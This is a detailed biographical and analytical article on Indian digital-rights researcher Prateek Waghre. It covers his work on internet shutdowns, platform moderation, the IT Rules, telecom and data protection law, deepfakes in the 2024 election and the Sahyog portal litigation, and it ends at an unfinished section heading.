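# Prateek Waghre: a career in Indian technology policy and digital rights

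## From Akamai to the Takshashila Institution, 2019–2022

Prateek Waghre is an Indian technologist who turned to public policy research in 2019. He works on digital rights, which are civil liberties such as privacy and free expression as they apply to networks, devices and data. He first worked at the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru. He then became policy director and later executive director of the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights organisation. From 2025 he worked at Tech Policy Press and the Tech Global Institute.

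Before that, according to the Takshashila Institution's staff biography, *Prateek Waghre*, he earned an engineering degree at Manipal Institute of Technology, worked as an application developer at the consulting firm Accenture and edited WATBlog, a technology blog. He then spent eight years at Akamai Technologies in consulting and product management.

Akamai runs a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers in many places that hold copies of online content close to its users. When someone opens a shopping site, the browser fetches the page and then the images, scripts and style files that the page needs. The site's owner has often placed these files at an address belonging to a CDN, which directs each request to a nearby server. That server returns its stored copy or fetches a fresh one from the owner's server and keeps it for the next visitor. Pages load faster, and the owner's servers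 carry less traffic. This arrangement also makes a web page depend on many addresses besides the one in the browser's address bar, though most users never notice. That dependence was central to an early study by Waghre at Takshashila.

According to the Takshashila Institution, Waghre worked there from 2019 to 2022. He was a research analyst in its High Tech Geopolitics Programme, which covered internet shutdowns, content moderation and platform regulation.

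### Internet shutdowns and the Kashmir whitelist

An internet shutdown is a government order that cuts or restricts internet access in an area. In *Look at the numbers*, a late-2019 op-ed for the news site ThePrint, Waghre listed the documented shutdowns in India for each year from 2012 to 2018: 3, 5, 6, 14, 31, 79 and 134. He gave 91 for 2019, which still had some weeks left. Rohini Lakshané's *India* (2020) gives a total of 121 for the full year.

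Waghre analysed internet shutdowns using the framework of "Radically Networked Societies", webs of connected people who share an identity, real or imagined, and an immediate common cause. The internet lets such groups mobilise faster than the state can respond, and a shutdown is an attempt to slow them down. Waghre expected shutdowns to lose their effect. Protesters in Hong Kong were already using Bridgefy, an app that passes messages between phones over Bluetooth, and people with a real grievance may take to the streets when the government cuts them off. He wanted the state to respond faster instead, as the Bengaluru police had done in September 2016, when they used Twitter to counter rumours during protests over river water. His forecast that shutdowns would lose their effect lacked evidence from India, as he offered no Indian case in which one had failed to slow a protest. His example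 of police monitoring social media before the Supreme Court's 2019 verdict on the disputed religious site at Ayodhya also somewhat weakens his argument, since by his own account the police registered far too many cases.

The Kashmir study had firmer evidence. In August 2019, the Indian government cut off all communications in Jammu and Kashmir. The Supreme Court ordered a review in January 2020, and the regional government responded by allowing slow 2G mobile access to a "whitelist" of approved sites, which grew from 153 entries to 301 within a week. In *Analysis of URLs Whitelisted in Jammu and Kashmir*, Lakshané and Waghre (2020) examined how much of that list a resident could use.

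They first opened every entry on an unrestricted connection and set aside 31 that they could not test: duplicates, malformed addresses, pages that returned errors, and services the government had named without giving an address. They then tested the remaining 270 with a browser extension that blocked everything not on the list. They judged 58 sites usable, 68 partly usable, and 144 unusable.

The main reason was that the whitelist left out the CDN domains that many web pages rely on. A typical page on a mobile device makes about 70 requests, many of them to CDN domains such as akamaized.net, which belongs to Waghre's former employer. Amazon's Indian site barely functioned, and the railway booking site lost its layout. The site of the region's Public Works Department loaded fully because it requested nothing from other domains, which Lakshané and Waghre call uncommon. Logins failed for a similar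 reason. The government had approved ICICI Bank's home page but not the subdomain where customers sign in, and only two of the 15 banking sites had a reachable login page. None of the four webmail services worked.

The two researchers acknowledge that "usable" was their own judgement. They also tested at 10 megabits per second, far faster than 2G, and did not try to log in, send an email or make a payment. Those choices probably made the whitelist look more usable than it was, so 126 is better read as an upper limit for websites. They did not test mobile apps, which often use different addresses. Lakshané later said that a fifth of the whitelist was usable, which matches the 58 sites that worked properly.

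The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, cited the test as empirical confirmation that the order was based on a misunderstanding of how the modern web works. The government expanded the list several times before scrapping it, a decision Lakshané does not attribute to the study. Waghre spoke at Nullcon, an information security conference, in March 2020. He later repeated his point about diminishing returns in a documentary by the broadcaster CNA. According to the Takshashila Institution's summary, he said that repeated shutdowns end up hurting only the average user.

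### Platforms as arbiters of truth

Waghre's second subject was the rumours that governments often cite to justify shutdowns. He preferred the term "information disorder" to "fake news". Information disorder covers false or misleading information, whether or not people spread it to deceive, and genuine material that people share to cause harm.

In *Tackling Information Disorder, the malaise of our times*, an early 2020 op-ed for the newspaper Deccan Herald, Waghre doubted that the platforms' new policies would do much. Facebook had just banned deepfakes, videos in which an algorithm inserts a person who was not there. He pointed out that the ban would miss lightly edited clips, and that detection software struggles with real footage presented in a false context, which is common in India. He also had little hope for the Oversight Board, the panel Facebook was creating to hear appeals, because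 the company removed nearly 12 billion pieces of content a quarter. He did not want governments to weaken WhatsApp's encryption, although he called the app the main vehicle for disinformation operations in India. He argued that measures aimed only at platforms address the supply of dubious claims but not people's demand for them.

The pandemic gave him a larger case. Waghre and Seth (2020), in *Analysing Digital Platforms’ Responses to COVID-19 Information Disorder*, compared Facebook and Instagram, WhatsApp, TikTok, Google, YouTube, Twitter and ShareChat, an Indian-language social network. They sorted the companies' responses into four groups:

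- **Funding:** grants to fact-checkers, journalists and researchers.
- **Interface:** panels and search results that put health authorities first.
- **Information flows:** lower ranking for debunked posts, limits on advertisements, and WhatsApp's rule that users could pass a much-forwarded message to only one chat at a time.
- **Policy:** new rules, amended rules, or existing rules applied to the virus.

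WhatsApp estimated that its limit had cut the sharing of such messages by as much as 70%. But platforms moderated content inconsistently. Twitter deleted posts by the presidents of Brazil and Venezuela and by the Indian film star Rajinikanth. Neither Twitter nor Facebook removed Donald Trump's posts promoting hydroxychloroquine or suggesting disinfectant as a cure, yet Twitter restricted the hashtags ordinary users were adding to posts about the disinfectant remark. In India, no platform reportedly acted on posts claiming that coordinated clapping would kill the virus.

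Waghre and Seth concluded that a frightened public had given platforms the authority to be "arbiters of truth", and that louder demands for intervention in political speech would follow. They also thought the Indian government would very probably seek more control over platforms. New rules arrived eight months later, so that forecast held up well. The comparison is weaker evidence because it relies heavily on the companies' own announcements, and Waghre and Seth said it was too early to judge whether any of the measures worked. They made no formal recommendations.

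Waghre returned to the worry about concentrated power in his press work that year. In an op-ed for ThePrint on Coronil, a herbal product that the yoga teacher Ramdev promoted as a COVID-19 cure, Seth and Waghre wrote that platforms leave gaps for people who spread falsehoods if they act separately, but may become "content cartels" if they coordinate too well. In September 2020, Waghre told the news site The Quint that companies need to cooperate because manipulation campaigns run across several platforms, but that cooperation lets them decide together what stays online. He did not propose a solution. Takshashila Institution republished his remarks. He commented on platforms' public policy teams for The Indian Express in the same month, and also wrote for The Diplomat.

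### Governing digital communication networks

By 2021, governments in several countries were turning to competition law to limit the power of large technology companies. *Governance of DCNs I* (Waghre and Ramprasad, 2021) examined which of the harms people attribute to these companies competition law could address. It is the most ambitious of Waghre's Takshashila papers.

They began by replacing the usual terms. "Social media" can leave out WhatsApp, "digital platforms" includes taxi apps, and "Big Tech" refers to a handful of mostly American firms. They used "digital communication network" (DCN) instead, which has three components: a capability (instant, cheap communication over the internet), the operators who build it, and the networks of people who use it. A service qualifies if it affects all three of competition, data and public narratives. YouTube's live video and Clubhouse's audio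 rooms therefore count, while Amazon, Netflix and Uber do not. The definition focuses on effects across a whole society and leaves out matters such as the working conditions of gig workers.

Waghre and Ramprasad then collected harms from reports by governments, international bodies, academics and civil society. They classified each harm in several ways. Some are market failures, such as market power, unequal information, or costs that fall on outsiders. Others are social problems, for which they drew up 13 headings, and they linked many of these to cognitive biases. They also asked whether the networks had created a harm or had enlarged an older one. Four entries show how the scheme works:

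| Harm | Market failure | Social problem | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm favours its own products over rivals' on its platform | Market power | None listed | Not classified |
| Tracking and micro-targeting of users at scale | Market power | Privacy impact | New |
| Rapid spread of low-quality or false information | None listed | Information integrity | Enlarged |
| Targeted abuse of minority groups | None listed | Crime, harassment, social division, suppression | Enlarged |

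Most of the harms to competition, and some of those involving data, can be described as market failures, but many other harms cannot. Roughly two thirds of the social problems in the table are older than the networks, which have made them worse. Waghre and Ramprasad concluded that competition policy alone would not be enough, because it could remedy only some of the harms, and only in the few jurisdictions willing to use it, while the networks' effects are global. They called for a mix of policy, new social norms and changed behaviour, and for research on the networks' psychological and social effects in India.

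Their tables support that conclusion more strongly than their text does. Several of the market failures they list involve unequal information or harm to outsiders, for which the usual remedies are disclosure rules, privacy law or taxes. Breaking up a company would not by itself show users what data it collects.

The classification is weaker evidence about the harms themselves. The sources include the European Commission, a committee of the US House of Representatives and the British and Australian governments, so the list reflects what worried officials in those places. Waghre and Ramprasad treated a harm's appearance in such reports as a sign that it was a priority in policy debate. They did not measure how common or severe each harm was, in India or elsewhere, and they relied on their own judgment to decide whether a harm was new or enlarged. They also chose not to count government inaction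 as a failure, reasoning that regulators were still framing their responses.

A companion paper, *Governance of Digital Communication Networks II* (Waghre and GK, 2021), covered the networks' benefits. It described economic gains, such as income for video creators and cheaper access to customers for small firms, and five kinds of action that the networks make easier: producing and consuming information, interacting, forming and expressing identity, organising, and moving money. During India's second wave of COVID-19, people used these services to search for hospital beds and medicine, which was possible because of the same low cost and speed that help rumours spread. Waghre and GK relied on examples because they did not think the benefits could be precisely quantified. Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union were considering laws against "online harms", and India might follow. Waghre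 and GK warned that a law framed that way could miss a harm's offline social causes and damage useful networks.

### The law on intermediaries

Waghre also wrote a newsletter, The Information Ecologist, through which he came to know Ben Whitelaw, a host of the podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech. He explained the Indian law on online content in the podcast's April 2025 episode *Can't Take(down) A Joke?*. The main statute is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act), which Parliament wrote largely with e-commerce and cybercrime in mind. Its "safe harbour" protects intermediaries, the services that carry or host other people's content, from liability for what users post, as long as the services meet certain conditions. The government sets many of those conditions through the IT Rules, 2021, which it issued under the Act in February 2021, during mass protests by farmers and a dispute with Twitter over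 takedown orders. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) administers the part on intermediaries, and the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting administers the part on streaming services and digital news publishers. Social media platforms above a threshold, which Waghre and GK give as five million users, must appoint compliance officers in India, whom the state can hold responsible if the company disobeys. Large messaging services must be able to trace who first sent a message, which is hard to reconcile with end-to-end encryption. News publishers answer to their own grievance officer, then to an industry body, then to a government body, although courts have suspended parts of that scheme. Intermediaries originally had to tell users not to post prohibited material, but a 2022 amendment required them to make "reasonable efforts" to stop users from posting it, a phrase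 the rules do not define. A 2023 amendment required intermediaries to act on anything about the Union government that an official fact-checking unit flagged as fake, false or misleading. The Bombay High Court struck down the 2023 amendment as unconstitutional in 2024, and the government appealed to the Supreme Court.

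## Policy director and executive director at the Internet Freedom Foundation

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) grew out of SaveTheInternet.in, a volunteer campaign for net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all online traffic equally. The campaign collected more than 1.2 million signatures against plans to charge different prices for different online services. The Reuters Institute's *Internet freedom and independent press in 2023* (2023) credits it with stopping Free Basics, Facebook's programme offering Indians free access to a limited set of websites. The organisers founded IFF in August 2016, and it became a staffed organisation in 2018 under Apar Gupta, a lawyer and co-founder.

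The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) goes to court, lobbies ministries and members of parliament, and explains digital rights to the public, according to APC, an international network of civil society groups. Its money comes from within India, and *Defending the digital republic*, its appeal for new trustees, puts the number of donors in the thousands. IFF's litigation, lobbying and public education often overlap. Its Zombie Tracker, for example, records prosecutions under a section of the IT Act that the Supreme Court struck down in 2015, and IFF used the findings to support a further case in that court. IFF's lawyers also helped a journalists' group seek the return of 4G to Jammu and Kashmir in 2020, while Waghre was testing the region's whitelist.

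Waghre joined the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) in 2022. *Internet Freedom Foundation*, an entry on the website of the Austrian arts organisation Ars Electronica, includes a staff list from that year that names him as policy director under Gupta. IFF announced a leadership transition in July 2023, but Waghre still signed a letter as policy director on 31 October, and the press was calling him executive director by late December. Gupta's term ended in November, so Waghre most likely took over that month. He held the post for about a year. IFF published a farewell to him on 2 November 2024, and Gupta returned that month as founder director. The published biographies of the two men do not explain either change.

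### Telecoms and data protection

Waghre's best-documented work at IFF was on telecoms law. In September 2022, the Department of Telecommunications published a draft bill to replace statutes from 1885 and 1933. He and his IFF colleague Anushka Jain assessed the draft with staff of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, in *Internet Impact Brief* (Biyani, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022). They objected that it widened the definition of a "telecommunication service" and added onerous requirements.

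The definition matters because telecom companies operate under government licence, and the state can make them verify their customers' identities, intercept messages and suspend service. If a messaging app counts as a telecom service, it may face the same duties, including some it cannot meet without weakening its encryption.

Parliament passed a revised bill in December 2023, three days after the government introduced it. Waghre, by then executive director, explained his objections in Scroll's *Telecom bill increases government control of the internet, warn experts*. He thought the new definitions could still be read to include more internet services. On that reading, the government could require biometric verification before people used the internet, and a service that failed to meet official encryption standards could lose its licence. Even on the narrow reading, anyone who wanted a phone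 connection would have to give biometric data. He also counted 46 matters that the bill left to later rules, without criteria for what those rules could contain. Many of the powers, including the power to take over a service, came from the 1885 Act with only minor changes.

The communications minister replied that the bill did not cover online apps. Telecom companies welcomed it as a simpler system, and their trade association called the bill's conditions for interception strict. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates internet freedom by country, sided with the critics, finding that the Act gave the government broad powers to restrict and intercept online communications.

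A later order supports Waghre's reading more than the minister's. In November 2025, the telecoms department used rules made under the Act to require messaging apps, including WhatsApp, to work only while the user's registered SIM card is in the phone. The order shows that powers under the Act can apply to messaging apps, though it does not settle whether those apps are telecom services.

IFF had a similar complaint about data protection. It had long criticised a clause in the Personal Data Protection Bill, introduced in 2019, that let the government exempt its own agencies. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022, saying that the 81 amendments proposed by a parliamentary committee called for a new legal framework. Parliament passed a shorter law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in August 2023, but kept the exemption. The Act lets the government exempt any state body it names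 on grounds such as security and public order.

IFF also objected that the government would appoint the members of the board that enforces the law, and that the Act narrowed citizens' right to obtain information from public bodies. Under the older law, officials could withhold personal information if it had no bearing on public activity or if releasing it would invade someone's privacy without good reason. The new Act removed those conditions, leaving a general exemption for personal information. The government said the change brought the right to information into line with the right to privacy, which the Supreme Court had recognised in 2017. Another provision of the older law still allows exempt information to be released in the public interest, but officials make the initial decision.

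The government brought the change into force in November 2025, along with the Act's first rules. By May 2026, the Supreme Court was hearing a challenge, which BOOM's *On Solitude, Surveillance, And The Luxury To Be Let Alone* describes as a dispute over whether reporting on public officials could become a data violation. These objections were IFF's institutional position while Waghre ran its policy work, so they are weaker evidence of his personal views than the telecoms brief he co-wrote.

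### Government fact-checking

In 2020, Waghre had worried that platforms were becoming arbiters of truth. The 2023 amendment to the IT Rules would have given the state a similar role in matters concerning itself. The fact-checking unit would have flagged posts rather than deleted them, but a platform that left a flagged post online would have risked losing its safe harbour. Platforms with millions of posts would have had little reason to take that risk for a single one.

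In April 2023, IFF objected that the government would be judging claims about its own conduct, and that the rules did not define "fake", "false" or "misleading". It also argued that the amendment bypassed the IT Act's procedure for blocking content, which requires the government to give reasons on specified grounds. The government answered that false claims about its work could cause harm, and that it was best placed to know the facts. It also told the Bombay High Court that platforms could keep a flagged post online with a disclaimer.

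That last argument has some merit, since a disclaimer restricts speech less than removal does. But the platform would have chosen between the two, and deleting the post was its safest legal option.

Two High Court judges disagreed about the amendment in January 2024. The government set up the unit in March anyway, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next day. In September, a third judge decided the High Court case against the government. The wider dispute continues, and in April 2026 Amnesty International (2026) listed the executive's powers to fact-check and classify content among the issues still before the courts. It also criticised the government for proposing more amendments in the meantime.

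### Robots in healthcare

MeitY's draft National Robotics Strategy of 2023 named healthcare as one of four priority sectors. It proposed robots for surgery, sanitation, patient monitoring, telemedicine and rehabilitation, partly because India's population is ageing and will need more long-term care. The draft acknowledged that the country lacked the skilled staff, manufacturing capacity and infrastructure to use them efficiently.

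Disha Verma, an associate policy counsel who had spent nearly three years in health policy, wrote *IFF's Submission on the Draft National Robotics Strategy* (Verma, 2023). Waghre signed the covering letter, and IFF thanked him for his assistance. The submission therefore shows what IFF chose to work on under him, but the arguments are Verma's.

She wanted robots to assist health workers and not to replace them. In Japan, staff had to move, clean, start up and constantly watch the care robots that were supposed to save them work, and explain them repeatedly to residents. She expected the burden to be heavier in India, where many health workers have little experience with digital tools. Her other recommendations dealt with what happens to the patient:

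- **Liability:** a human should supervise automated decisions, because a patient harmed by an unsupervised machine may struggle to establish who is responsible.
- **Consent:** health workers need training, since a doctor who does not understand how a system reached its output cannot explain it to the patient.
- **Privacy:** hospitals should not use robots to monitor patients, at least until India had implemented and strengthened its data protection laws.
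- **Timing:** the government should assess the effects on human rights in all four priority sectors before introducing robots in any of them.

Some of her evidence is poor. Verma wrote that 14.4% of 10,624 robotic operations in American data had injured or killed the patient, and that 75.9% involved a malfunction. The 10,624 cases in the study she cited, by Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues, were reports of adverse events, not operations. People file such reports when something goes wrong, so these percentages do not measure how often robotic surgery fails. She also cited a survey of 12,000 people in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, of whom 47% would let a robot perform minor, non-invasive surgery. She predicted that the figure would be much lower in India, but had no Indian data.

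The case for supervision depends on the problem of liability, not on those numbers. The Indian Council of Medical Research had already asked for human control in its guidelines on AI. The demand for a nationwide assessment before any use is harder to defend, because it would delay a low-risk cleaning robot as long as a surgical one. It is unclear whether the submission changed the strategy.

### The AI advisory of March 2024

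Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, gave MeitY a more urgent problem. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for electronics and IT, said the answer broke the IT Rules. Google issued a clarification, but Chandrasekhar insisted that platforms were not exempt from the law, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*.

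On 1 March, MeitY issued an advisory to intermediaries and platforms. It required them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI model, and to label such models as fallible. It also required them to prevent bias, discrimination and threats to the integrity of elections. *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models*, a note by the law firm JSA, links the advisory to the Gemini dispute and to an earlier advisory on deepfakes from December 2023.

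The permission requirement had no clear limit, because every large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) makes some mistakes, and the advisory did not specify how many would make one unreliable. Its legal force was also doubtful, since advisories are not binding rules in India, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes. A company could still have good reason to obey, because the ministry presented the advisory as part of the conditions for safe harbour. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called it a "rushed foray into AI regulation".

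Chandrasekhar said within days that the requirement was meant for large platforms, not start-ups, though the advisory did not include this distinction. On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version kept the labelling requirement, but Inc42's *IT ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout* reports that it dropped both the permission requirement and the duty to send the government a status report.

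Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the reversal as evidence that the government could adapt quickly. The reversal was quick, but the ministry could have found the problem before publication by asking developers what "unreliable" would cover. For two weeks, companies had to guess whether they could release a product.

In his main article on AI from early 2024, which was about the general election, Waghre explained why he expected little from labels. He did not discuss the advisory in it.

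### Deepfakes and the 2024 election

India voted in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June 2024, with nearly a billion people eligible. Chandrasekhar said that India had "woken up earlier" than other countries to the danger of deepfakes. Waghre was more cautious about their effect, writing in a Deccan Herald op-ed, *Who can protect India's general elections from deepfakes and disinformation*, that it would always be difficult to establish what part generative AI had played in a result. He wrote that opaque party funding, unequal resources, weak institutions and existing social divisions would shape the campaign with or without generative AI.

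Waghre thought that technology companies, which distribute most of the material, lacked the capability to limit the damage. Analysts often identify fake videos by their visual glitches, but early clips from OpenAI's video generator Sora suggested that these would become rarer. Fake audio was already so hard to detect that investigations were often inconclusive. Generators can block certain requests, but their output varies, so these filters catch only some of the deceptive material. Simple techniques can remove many watermarks, and people can choose tools that never add them. The companies had just signed a new pledge on elections, but Waghre noted that they had signed voluntary codes before, with no clear results, and had since cut their safety teams.

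The Election Commission of India, which runs the vote and enforces a code of conduct for campaigns, could act against a deepfake only after someone had identified it. It relied on companies, fact-checkers and researchers to do that. Waghre saw no way for the commission to build its own technical capacity before the vote.

Waghre concluded that political parties had the most power to limit the harm from deepfakes and lacked only the intent. Their leaders could publicly promise not to use deepfakes and condemn supporters who did. The argument extends his 2020 view that measures aimed at platforms do not reduce the demand for falsehoods, although here he placed more responsibility on the politicians who benefit and less on the public.

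His account of the technical limits was sound for early 2024, but his remedy has weaknesses. A party can make a promise and leave the deception to unofficial supporters, whose links to it are hard to prove. Someone would still have to detect the fakes to know whether the party had kept its word. Waghre gave no example of such a promise working elsewhere. However, it required no new law and could take effect at once.

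In an open letter, IFF asked the candidates to commit publicly not to use deepfakes to mislead voters. Waghre told the news site FairPlanet that neither the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party nor any other political group had made that commitment. The FairPlanet article, *Deepfakes have penetrated India's general election*, also describes the arrest of a young man in Tamil Nadu that January for sharing a satirical AI video about a former chief minister of the state. The arrest helps to explain why a digital rights group might prefer a promise by politicians to broader police powers, since a law against synthetic video can easily be applied to satire as well as fraud.

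IFF also joined ten other organisations in a letter to the Election Commission about deepfakes, voter surveillance and surrogate advertising, in which outside groups pay for a party's campaign material. The Wire's *Concerned over technology affecting electoral outcomes* reports that the organisations also found the platforms' voluntary code of ethics inadequate. In a separate appeal, published as SFLC.in's *Joint Letters to ECI and Platform Companies on Generative AI*, IFF, two other groups and a number of individuals asked the Commission to press platforms to label AI-generated media clearly and provide tools that help users trace its source.

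These requests are somewhat at odds with Waghre's op-ed, which had described watermarks as brittle and the Commission as dependent on others for detection. The two positions are compatible if labels are a partial measure that can inform voters about material from people who follow the rules, even if it does not stop those who want to deceive.

In May, with voting under way, the Commission told parties to remove deepfakes from their accounts within three hours of learning about them. The instruction placed a duty on the parties, as Waghre had wanted, but it applied only after a fake had begun to spread.

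## Tech Policy Press and the Tech Global Institute, from 2025

Waghre's next post was a fellowship at Tech Policy Press, an American non-profit publication on technology, policy and democracy. It has more than 2,000 contributors, according to CPDP's *Ramsha Jahangir*, a profile on a conference website. The publication described Waghre as a fellow from at least March to September 2025. He was no longer writing as the head of an organisation, so the essays he wrote there are better evidence of his own views than most of IFF's output. Most of them are about how Indian officials restrict speech without following the procedures the law requires.

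### Sahyog and X's lawsuit

In *X in India*, published on 23 March 2025, Waghre discussed a lawsuit that X, formerly Twitter, had just brought against the Indian government. The case is about two sections of the IT Act.

Section 69A lets the government order a service to block content on listed grounds, such as the security of the state, public order and relations with foreign countries. A company that disobeys faces penalties. The order must be in writing, give reasons and follow a procedure set out in rules from 2009, but these safeguards are limited because the government can keep its orders confidential. On Ctrl-Alt-Speech, Waghre said that if the government ordered Twitter to remove one of his posts, the company could not show him the order or tell him which ground it relied on, so he would struggle to challenge it. Twitter contested a group of these orders in 2022, but the Karnataka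 High Court ruled against it and made it pay five million rupees (about $58,000) in costs.

Under Section 79(3)(b), an intermediary loses its safe harbour protection if it has "actual knowledge" of unlawful content and leaves it online. In 2015 the Supreme Court narrowed that phrase to mean a court order or a notice from an authorised government agency, so an ordinary user's complaint does not count. The government has since authorised more and more agencies to send notices, and none of them has to follow the Section 69A procedure. The railways department received the power in December 2024 and used it seven times in about three months, including against posts about overcrowded trains and a stampede at New Delhi railway station.

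Sahyog, which means "cooperation", is a Home Ministry portal through which government departments send these takedown orders directly to platforms. X asked the Karnataka High Court to declare that Section 79(3)(b) gives officials no power to order removals, and to protect the company from being forced to join the portal. Waghre noted that X had not challenged the IT Rules, 2021, although he considered their obligations the most burdensome.

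In its defence, the government told the court that Section 69A produces orders, with penalties for disobedience, while Section 79(3)(b) produces notices, which affect only a platform's safe harbour. Waghre replied that a notice is effectively a takedown order, because no platform would risk its legal protection over a post. That is slightly overstated, since by his own account some of the posts the railways had complained about were still online. But he was right about the incentive, and the fact-checking amendment would have created the same one.

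There is also a practical case for Sahyog. *X is taking the Indian government to court over content moderation tools* (Prakash, 2025) reported that the government considered it essential for tackling harmful content, and that Amazon, Google and Meta were willing to comply. A parliamentary committee later complained that intermediaries were not removing unlawful material when asked. Speed matters a great deal for some of that material, such as images of child abuse, but much less for a video of a crowded train. The government could keep a fast channel for the worst content without giving the railways department access to it.

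On 24 September 2025, Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's petition. James (2026) reported in *Karnataka High Court Issues Notice To Centre On X Corp's Appeal* that the judge treated Section 79(3)(b) as a standalone power to issue blocking orders. On that reading, he went further than the government, which had called them notices. He also held that X could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech because, according to South First, he considered it available only to Indian citizens. Asianet Newsable quotes him calling the portal "a beacon of cooperation between citizens and intermediaries".

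JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) called the reasoning weak because the constitutional guarantee of equality does protect foreign companies. A further difficulty is that X's main argument was about what the statute allows officials to do, which does not depend on a company's nationality.

Prakash had predicted that India would win. Waghre had made no forecast, but thought Elon Musk, X's owner, might decide an appeal was not worth pursuing. X appealed on 14 November, as Plumber (2025) reported in *X Corp Moves Karnataka High Court In Appeal Against Ruling*. X told the appeal judges that it had received 29,118 requests in the first half of 2025.

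Indian citizens and publishers have also gone to court, and the objection about nationality does not apply to them. In July 2026 the Supreme Court paused four High Court cases while it considered the government's request that it hear them instead. Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* lists them as the appeals by X and by DigiPub, a foundation for digital news publishers, and two petitions in the Bombay High Court, one of them by the comedian Kunal Kamra. The Bombay court then adjourned both petitions indefinitely, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*.

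Takedowns continued despite the pause. In August 2026, Singh described officials using Section 79(3)(b) to make Meta and X remove posts, with little transparency or legal recourse (*‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, 2026). X was also asking the Gujarat High Court to change a direction requiring it to join Sahyog (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026). In October, the Supreme Court saw a use for the portal, and the judges said they expected much more from it than it could yet do (Hindustan Times, *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material*, 2026).

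### Grok and the "informal discussions"

The March essay also covered Grok, the AI chatbot built into X. In the previous days, Indian users had asked it to list and rate false statements by Prime Minister Modi, to describe the role of the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, the ruling party's ideological parent, in the freedom movement, and to name influencers who spread fake news. The accounts it listed as spreading fake news were mostly right-wing. Supporters of the ruling party responded by asking it for lists of "anti-Hindu" accounts, and Grok's replies often contradicted their claims.

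Waghre thought many users misunderstood how language models work. Most of the examples he had seen leaned away from right-wing views, but nobody had analysed them statistically, and he thought it too early to give the chatbot a political label. He set aside whether its answers were accurate or neutral, and was more interested in how the government reacted.

The government's response was much quieter than in the Gemini dispute of 2024, when a minister publicly accused Google of breaking the IT Rules. On 19 March 2025, the news channel CNBC-TV18 reported that the government had contacted X with concerns. Officials presented the problem as abusive Hindi slang, not political content, and stressed that they had sent no formal notice and were only holding "informal discussions". Two days later, The Times of India reported that people whose questions drew "inflammatory" replies might face "criminal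 action".

Waghre connected the softer tone to the balance of power between the Indian government, the Trump administration and Musk. The American government was hostile to foreign regulation of its companies, and Musk was close to Trump. Musk's satellite internet service, Starlink, had just signed agreements with India's two largest telecom companies, and Tesla stood to gain from lower Indian import duties. Waghre feared that the two governments and Musk would pursue their own interests at the expense of due process and Indian citizens.

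His argument about due process is sound. A formal notice identifies the rule a company has supposedly broken, and the company can challenge the notice in court, but a private conversation may get the same result without leaving anything to challenge. The threat to users is even harder to justify, because a person who asks a chatbot a question does not write the answer and often cannot predict it.

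The evidence for what happened is weaker, because both news reports relied on unnamed sources. Waghre said it was unclear whether the official had raised criminal action unprompted or in reply to a reporter, and he identified no user whom the police had charged. Formal action had not gone well in 2024 either. It led to the March AI advisory, which he called "highly problematic", though critics could at least read it and object.

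### Punishment before the hearing

Waghre widened the argument in *Carrots, Sticks and Shaping Speech in India*, published on 6 June 2025. He argued that India's speech laws were already deficient, and that the executive made them worse by applying them selectively and combining them with tax investigations, police cases and public money.

His clearest example was Vikatan, a Tamil-language magazine. In February 2025 it published a cartoon of Modi sitting in chains beside Donald Trump. On 15 February its whole website became inaccessible. The IT ministry denied ordering the block, and The Hindu later reported that the order came from the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting. That ministry had summoned the magazine to a hearing, but its notice reportedly mentioned only the cartoon, not the block. The magazine went to the Madras High Court, which allowed the site to return once Vikatan had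 removed the cartoon, pending a ruling on whether the cartoon was lawful.

Waghre considered this a net loss, even though the website came back. The government had blocked the entire site when it objected only to the cartoon, then restored it but kept the cartoon offline without having proved it illegal. He found a hearing about a cartoon absurd, but thought the ministry should have held it before blocking anything. The court's order can be defended as a quick way to restore a news site, but it also gives officials a reason to start with an excessive block next time.

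In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought a four-day conflict after a terrorist attack in Kashmir. In *India's Information Politics In A Geopolitical Conflict* (2025), Waghre described how the government blocked the whole website of The Wire, an Indian news outlet, over a single story, citing technical limitations. The story was based on a CNN report that Pakistan might have shot down at least one of India's French-built Rafale jets. The Wire got its site back after agreeing to remove the story, while CNN's report apparently drew no action.

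Waghre divided India's "information politics" into suppression, mostly by the state, and the projection of favourable narratives by political parties, loosely connected supporters, paid networks and television channels. During the conflict, X said it had received orders to block more than 8,000 accounts in India. Meanwhile, television channels falsely reported conquests of Pakistani territory.

He did not object to every wartime restriction, and called an instruction not to broadcast troop movements understandable. Defenders of the wider measures compared them with the European Union's restrictions on Russian outlets after the invasion of Ukraine. Waghre argued that the measures were counterproductive because Indians could not see much of what the rest of the world was reading, and so were poorly placed to dispute it. He also argued that foreigners form a lasting opinion of a government by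 watching how it treats its critics in peacetime. He called this "reputational debt" and said it makes the government's denials less credible in a crisis. He hypothesized that this debt changes slowly, but had no measure of foreign opinion before or after the conflict. His point about Indian readers is stronger because it does not depend on foreign opinion.

### Paid influencers and the Broadcasting Bill

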